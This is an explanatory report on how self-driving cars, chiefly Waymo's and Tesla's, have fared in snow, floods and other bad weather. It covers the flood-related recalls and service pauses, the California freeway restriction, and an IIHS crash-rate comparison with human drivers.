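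In the letter, the agency also lists public statements by Tesla and Elon Musk and asks whether they match what the system can do. These include Tesla's claim that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and Musk's claim that it can operate in all conditions. Tesla has also said that a technique it calls direct photon counting removes the effect of glare on its cameras, and the agency has asked for the tests behind that claim.

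The nine crashes show that the warnings can fail, but not how often they do. The investigators started from crashes, so they would not have come across drives on which the system warned the driver in time. If Tesla supplies the monthly mileage and alarm counts the agency has requested, those figures may allow an estimate of the failure rate. The conditions the agency names are glare, fog and airborne dust. Falling snow can block a camera's view in much the same way, but none of the published documents describes a crash in snow.

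Tesla's answers were due on August 12, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave the company more time for some of them. Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD to early users on November 21. In the release notes, reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), Tesla promises better speed control in bad weather and driver monitoring that works more often when drivers wear hats or sunglasses. It also says the monitoring is less strict in the faster driving profiles. By early December 2026, NHTSA appeared to have announced neither a recall over poor visibility nor an end to the investigation.

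## How self-driving cars have fared in snow and other bad weather on public roads

Human drivers' record is the natural standard for judging self-driving cars in snow. People crash more often in snow too, so a self-driving car doesn't have to be faultless to match them.

### How people do in snow

In *Effects of Snowfalls on Motor Vehicle Collisions, Injuries, and Fatalities* (2005), Eisenberg and Warner matched daily weather records with 1.4 million fatal crashes in 48 US states from 1975 to 2000. They did the same with more than 36 million less serious crashes from the 1990s in 17 of those states.

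| Kind of crash | Number on snow days compared with dry days |
|---|---|
| Property damage only | 45% more |
| Non-fatal injury | 23% more |
| Fatal | 7% fewer |

Fatal crashes probably drop because people slow down. The US Federal Highway Administration estimates that speeds on main city roads fall by 30–40% when the surface is snowy or slushy. A car going 35% slower carries 58% less kinetic energy into a collision.

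The table gives crashes per day, but people drive less on snowy days. If traffic fell by a fifth, the same figures would mean 81% more property-damage crashes per mile and 16% more fatal ones. Driverless cars are normally compared with human drivers by crashes per mile, and on that measure human drivers probably do worse in snow than the table suggests.

Eisenberg and Warner also found that the first snowy day of the year had 14% more fatal crashes than later ones, and 34% more among elderly drivers. Drivers may need a day or two to remember how long a car takes to stop in snow. A network's performance in snow doesn't decline over the summer, which could be an advantage on the first snowy day. But retraining the network for other conditions can make it slightly worse in snow.

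### Waymo's winters

Waymo tested its cars in snow near Lake Tahoe, and in October 2017 it announced that it would take them to the Detroit area for the winter, with people at the wheel. In October 2025, Waymo was still working on snow. It wrote that its cars could already handle rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures, and that it was using the same methods to prepare for snowier weather.

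Waymo spent the following winter in several cities with cold climates. Hunt's *Waymo is tweaking its self-driving car tech to navigate in heavy snowfall* (2026) describes footage that the company released from six places. In Philadelphia, a car drove along a lightly dusted street that a plough had just cleared. The clips from New York, Denver and Detroit showed tougher conditions. Waymo chose the clips, so they are evidence that its cars can drive on such streets, but not of how often the people at the wheel had to step in.

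Most of the problems Waymo described to Hunt had little to do with following a lane. Its electric cars need different charging patterns in the cold, and each city clears roads, closes them and changes public transport in its own way. Waymo said the cars could already steer around snowbanks but might still stop next to one to let a passenger out. The passenger can then tap a "pull ahead" button in the app or ask support staff to find a clearer spot.

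Denver, the first of these cities where Waymo planned to carry passengers, had a warm and dry winter. In *Despite not-so-snowy winter, Waymo still steering toward 2026 Denver rollout*, Fish (2026) reports Waymo's answer that whatever one car learns benefits the whole fleet, so snowstorms in Minneapolis would also prepare the cars in Denver. This shared learning may not cover local conditions, since Waymo had told Hunt it was still learning how each city responds to snow.

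### Which snowy cities have a service

Denver is the only one of these cities with public riders. Waymo began accepting them from a sign-up list on September 1, 2026, within a 60-square-mile area, according to CBS News' *Waymo begins offering rides in Denver*. KUNC's *Waymo has arrived in Denver* (2026) describes a reporter's uneventful ride that September. Scott Moura, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, answered "We'll see" when KUNC asked whether the cars would be safer than human drivers in Denver's bad weather and roadworks.

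A self-driving service can open in a snowy city before it runs in snow. Waymo had launched in Denver, but in late November the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) noted that the company was still testing its vehicles in snow and winter conditions. By early December, no published report appeared to describe passengers in Denver riding in a driverless car while it was snowing.

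Waymo's cars drove in Detroit with specialists at the wheel from November 2025 until early October 2026, when the company removed them. *Driverless cars hit the streets of downtown Detroit* (Kast and Grainer, 2026) also reports this change. The first passengers were to be Waymo employees, and the company gave no date for a public service. Sam Abuelsamid, an analyst quoted in the Arizona Daily Star's *Waymo begins fully autonomous testing in Detroit, other northern cities* (2026), expected a limited service by the end of 2026 and a wider one early in 2027.

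Waymo is further behind in Philadelphia. It had been testing there since July 2025, but in October 2026 it still had a trained specialist in every car, and Pennsylvania did not permit it to drive without one. PhillyVoice's *After testing in Philly for more than a year* (2026) adds that Waymo had not opened a public driverless service in any city in the Northeast.

| City | Latest reported position | Public driverless rides during snowfall |
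|---|---|---|
| Denver | Public riders since September 2026 | None reported |
| Detroit | Driverless tests since October 2026, employees as first riders | No public service |
| Philadelphia | Tests with a driver in every car | No public service |
| New York | Tests in the winter of 2025–26 | No public service |
| Minneapolis | Tests in the winter of 2025–26, one of several northern cities under consideration | No public service |

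Waymo designed the sensors and software of its newer vehicle, the Ojai, partly for snow. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo launches services with cheaper robotaxi in Los Angeles* (2026) reports that the company first put about 100 of them into use in Los Angeles, San Francisco and Phoenix. None of those cities gets much snow, so rides there don't test the vehicle's winter driving.

### Other winter drivers

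Others tried self-driving vehicles in snow before Waymo did. In the winter of 2017–18, Minnesota's transport department tested a small electric shuttle made by the French company EasyMile on a closed road. The shuttle ran well in clear weather, but its sensors often registered falling, blowing or loose snow as an obstacle, causing it to slow or stop. Lidar filters are meant to remove such false obstacles, which in the shuttle's case could leave passengers stopped in the road.

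A later Minnesota project, goMARTI, began carrying the public in self-driving minivans in the small town of Grand Rapids in 2022. Its operator, May Mobility, kept a trained person at the wheel, a sensible precaution in a place with long winters. The project gave residents a useful service, but because the person could take over whenever the road got difficult, it doesn't show how the software would have managed alone.

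In Finland, the research institute VTT announced in December 2017 that its car Martti had driven itself at 40 km/h on a snow-covered road in Lapland. The company Sensible 4 designed its software for all weather and tested a small bus called Gacha around Helsinki before going bankrupt in 2022. These projects showed that slow driving on snow was possible on selected routes, but they carried too few people over too little distance to show how safe it was.

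Yandex, a Russian technology company, probably had more opportunities to drive in city snow than most of its Western competitors. In February 2018 it released a video of a test car on snowy Moscow streets, and in 2023 it opened a robotaxi trial in the city's Yasenevo district with an engineer still in the car. As with Waymo's clips, the company chose what outsiders could see. Moscow's winters make the testing more demanding, but the results are hard to judge without independent counts of crashes and interventions.

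Tesla has less driverless experience than Waymo in any weather. It began its robotaxi service in Austin in 2025 with a person in each car, and by late July 2026 it had driven only about 380,000 miles without supervision, according to Electrek. It is now preparing for a Michigan winter with cars that rely on cameras alone, while Waymo's also use lidar and radar. WJR's *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (2026) presents the two companies' arrival in the Detroit area as a contest between these approaches. The contest could be informative only if both companies drive in similar weather and publish their mileage. A difference in their results could also come from their software, their maps or how readily each company keeps its cars off the road.

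### San Antonio, April 2026

Driverless services run mostly in places with little snow, so heavy rain has tested them more severely. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road in San Antonio, Texas, where the speed limit was 40 mph (64 km/h), and the water swept it into Salado Creek (Navarro and Clayton, 2026, *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio*). Nobody was hurt.

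According to Waymo's filing, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected floodwater that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The software also needed to stop the car when it detected such water, so better sensors alone would not have been enough.

Waymo leaves the field for the cause blank, but a designer might plausibly prefer slowing to stopping because most water on a road is shallow. A car that stopped for every large puddle on a 40 mph road would annoy its passengers and might get hit from behind. The trade-off is between false alarms and misses, and a miss is worse because a driver may lose the car by driving slowly into a deep flood, whereas slowing down for a puddle only takes a few extra seconds.

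Waymo's safety board decided on a recall on April 24, and the company filed its report on May 6. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, all of which had the defective software. Waymo owned all of them and, on the day of the incident, had already changed how they operated, so none had to be taken to a garage.

According to the filing, Waymo used weather rules and map changes to keep its cars away from certain roads when flood risk was higher. It was still developing the final remedy, so a car that met deep water despite these restrictions could still have made the same mistake. Several news reports overstate the change by describing it as a software update that fixed the problem.

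### Atlanta, May 2026

On the afternoon of May 20, Waymo cars drove into floodwater in Atlanta, the second such incident in a month, according to AccuWeather's *Multiple Waymos drive into Atlanta floodwaters, marking second incident in a month* (2026). Storms had flooded roads across the city, and one weather station recorded 4.27 inches (108 millimetres) of rain in two hours. One empty Waymo car stalled on North Avenue with water almost up to its headlights. The flooding also submerged several ordinary cars, so human drivers made bad decisions too.

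The most detailed account comes from Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the local newspaper, whose 20-minute commute took two and a half hours. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) describes how her car got stuck three times:

1. The car tried to pull over for safety and drove into a flooded church car park. A customer service agent had to reverse it out.
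2. About 15 minutes later, it entered a flooded road at normal speed, jerked and stopped. It got out on its own after 5 to 10 minutes.
3. Under a bridge, other cars were getting through more easily in the left lane, where the water was lower. Her car took the right lane and got stuck again, and an agent reversed it out.

Each stop went wrong for a different reason. In the first, the fallback itself took the car into the water. The second was worse than San Antonio in that the car apparently didn't slow down, which suggests that it failed to recognise the flood or badly misjudged it. A person arriving at the bridge would probably have followed the cars that were getting through, much as drivers in snow follow the wheel tracks of the car ahead. Waymo says its cars can draw conclusions from what other road users do in winter, but this one either didn't or gave those conclusions too little weight.

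Waymo said that only one vehicle in Atlanta needed recovery and that "a handful" of others were briefly held up. According to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*, Waymo said its precautions hadn't worked because the flooding began before the National Weather Service had issued any warning, watch or advisory, and before Waymo's own internal triggers took effect. In San Antonio, two flash flood warnings were in force, according to FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars*. A rule tied to official warnings could have kept the San Antonio car off the road, but it wouldn't have helped in Atlanta. Waymo didn't answer the newspaper's question about floods not caused by weather, such as those from a burst water main.

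By late May, Waymo had temporarily paused its service in six cities: Atlanta, Nashville, San Antonio, Houston, Dallas and Austin. The company said its cars could drive in heavy rain but that it might pause them when the rain was intense or flash floods were possible (AccuWeather, *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents*, 2026). Service resumed within days in some cities, but it stayed paused in San Antonio until September while Waymo worked on its software, including its ability to detect floodwater. The company opened the San Antonio service to everyone on October 14 (KSAT, *Waymo launches fully autonomous ride-hailing service in San Antonio*, 2026).

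### San Francisco, November 2026

Five weeks later, on November 18, the problem appeared in San Francisco, where Waymo had some of its longest experience. The city had 2.31 inches (58.7 millimetres) of rain that day, its wettest November 18 since 1918. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) reports the mayor's count of at least five Waymo cars stranded in flooded streets. One passenger's car stopped at a flooded junction, and the company's staff got it into the right-hand lane only after half an hour of failed attempts.

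One Waymo car blocked traffic at a flooded junction beside the Panhandle park, and another stood disabled on Bayshore Boulevard. Waymo stopped the service at about 11 a.m., according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*, when some cars were already in trouble. Service resumed the next day.

Surprise explains this case less well than the one in Atlanta. A Waymo spokesperson said that the company had been watching the storm for hours and had reduced the number of cars on the road. That reduction may well have prevented other cars from getting stuck. But Waymo had evidently judged that the remaining cars could handle the conditions, and at least five of them got stuck.

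Before the next storm, Waymo instead paused its Bay Area service from 4 a.m. on November 23, citing severe rain forecasts, very high tides and the city's request that people avoid unnecessary travel. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports that officials expected widespread flooding and strong coastal winds. The pause was reasonable by the standard Waymo set for itself, and many human drivers also stayed off the road. But it left people without a service they might have wanted to use instead of driving.

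### Why a known hazard is still a problem

The pauses and map changes make cars less likely to meet a flood, but don't change how they respond to one. They are a quick way to reduce risk while engineers work on that harder problem. They fail when a flood appears at a place or time the rules don't cover.

The depth of water is also difficult to measure. From above, 10 centimetres and 50 centimetres of muddy water can look the same, and a calm surface often reflects lidar pulses away from the car. A detailed map that includes the height of the dry road could help. If the water's edge lies where the road is 10.4 metres above sea level, and the lowest point ahead is at 9.9 metres, the water there is about 50 centimetres deep. This calculation requires an accurate map and a visible edge, and it doesn't account for any hole the water has washed into the road. Waymo has not said whether its cars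 use this method.

Even with a perfect depth measurement, the car would still have to decide whether to drive on, stop or turn round, and the right choice depends on what is behind it as well as on the water ahead. If it drives on, it may stall. If it stops, it may block the only passable lane. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) mentions cars that had to drive around a Waymo standing in a flooded crosswalk. Turning round is often best, but the car must then briefly drive against traffic or find a side street.

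Waymo says its remote staff only suggest a path, but Knudsen described an agent reversing her car, and Infobae reported that staff manoeuvred a car from a distance. Both could be loose descriptions of a suggested path, since a passenger might not be able to tell the difference. Either way, in both cities a person outside the car had to solve a problem that the software couldn't.

Forecasters can usually predict snow further ahead than a flash flood, so rules for pausing service should work better in winter. They would also interrupt service more. An intense downpour in Atlanta may pass in an afternoon, but Denver gets snow on about 30 days a year, and snow can stay on side streets long after it stops falling. A company that paused for every snowy road would provide little service for much of the winter and would learn more slowly how to drive on those roads.

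### The freeway restriction is a separate matter

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11, a week before the San Francisco flood. The two events are easy to confuse because the DMV made the restriction public on November 17, the day before the storm. It gave no weather-related reason for it.

The DMV cited Waymo's "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones", where people and machines were at work. On November 5, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on U.S. Route 101. The next day, another tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. The department also pointed to similar incidents on May 18, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026).

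Waymo had already tried to correct the problem. It stopped freeway rides in May, recalled about 3,800 vehicles in June and returned to the freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). The June recall concerned construction zones and was separate from a May recall of about as many vehicles over flooding. Waymo's statement at the time of the May freeway pause also concerned construction zones (SFist, 2026), though some reports of the pause mention flooding as well.

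The restriction will stay until Waymo shows that it has corrected the faults. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the department wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road. Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents had involved no injuries or collisions. It also suspended passenger freeway rides in all its other markets but kept testing there with people behind the wheel.

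These failures happened without bad weather, but as in the floods, the cars had a lane to follow and should have left it or stopped. Gerstenecker and colleagues' simulated cars had the same weakness at construction sites and blocked roads. While Waymo's suspension lasts, its public service will provide no evidence about driverless cars on snowy highways, only about city streets.

### Sixty-eight per cent fewer crashes

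News reports cover stranded cars but not the thousands of uneventful trips, so judging overall safety requires counting crashes over millions of miles. IIHS, the insurer-funded road-safety institute, did this for Waymo's driverless cars in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. It reported in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that they had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places.

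Self-driving car companies must report even minor scrapes, while about half of all crashes by human drivers go unreported. To make the rates comparable, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the crash descriptions and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The human rate was 4.06 per million, as Smart Cities Dive reports.

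This method depends on judgement, but even if the researchers had missed half the crashes and the true number were 128, Waymo's rate would still be 37% lower than the human rate. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent, which fits Waymo's claim that its cars are about five times safer, if the claim refers to injuries.

| City | Waymo's crash rate compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% lower |
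| Los Angeles | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower |
| Austin | 4% higher |

The Austin sample is too small to show that Waymo was worse there. But the difference between Phoenix and San Francisco is a good reason not to expect the same advantage in a new city. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also points out that Waymo didn't drive on freeways during the study, although 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen there, and that its cars often drive empty, which leaves fewer people to be injured. The lack of freeway driving limits how far the result applies, and the empty trips mainly affect the injury figure.

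This is much stronger evidence than a company's own claims, but it isn't entirely independent because Waymo supplied the mileage. No other company volunteered its mileage, so IIHS couldn't calculate the others' crash rates. Tesla's 380,000 unsupervised miles would be too few for a reliable rate anyway, since human drivers would be expected to have only one or two crashes over that distance.

### What the study implies for snow

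IIHS gives no results by weather. Snow is extremely rare in Phoenix, Los Angeles and San Francisco, and Waymo's operation in Austin, which occasionally has ice, was small and new. Even if 0.1% of the 50 million miles had been in snow, human drivers at their average rate would have about 0.2 crashes over those 50,000 miles. A car that was much worse than a human could plausibly drive that far without crashing.

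Many crashes in snow have ordinary causes, such as a driver who looks at a phone or follows too closely. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. Careful spacing should also help on snow, as long as the car recognises that the road is slippery and leaves more room.

A driverless fleet would need to drive roughly 500,000 miles in snow without a police-reportable crash to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers in those conditions. This estimate assumes that snow raises the human crash rate by half, to about 6 per million miles, and uses the rule that the highest plausible rate is about 3 divided by the distance driven without a crash. If the fleet had one crash, it would need about 800,000 miles. Waymo's tens of thousands of miles in snow are far short of either distance, and people were at the wheel for most or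 all of them.

A commercial fleet could collect that much fairly quickly. If 100 cars each drove 150 miles a day on 30 snowy days, they would cover 450,000 miles in one winter. But the cars would have to keep driving when it snowed, and the company would have to publish how far they drove in each kind of weather.

Crash counts would still miss some of the problems in the floods, because a car that stops in a junction for half an hour may block an ambulance without hitting anything. They could also make a company's cars look safer than they are if it keeps them in the depot during the worst storms, since people who have to get to work still drive on those days and their crashes count towards the human average. A fair comparison would use human crashes from the same streets and hours in which the driverless cars were running.
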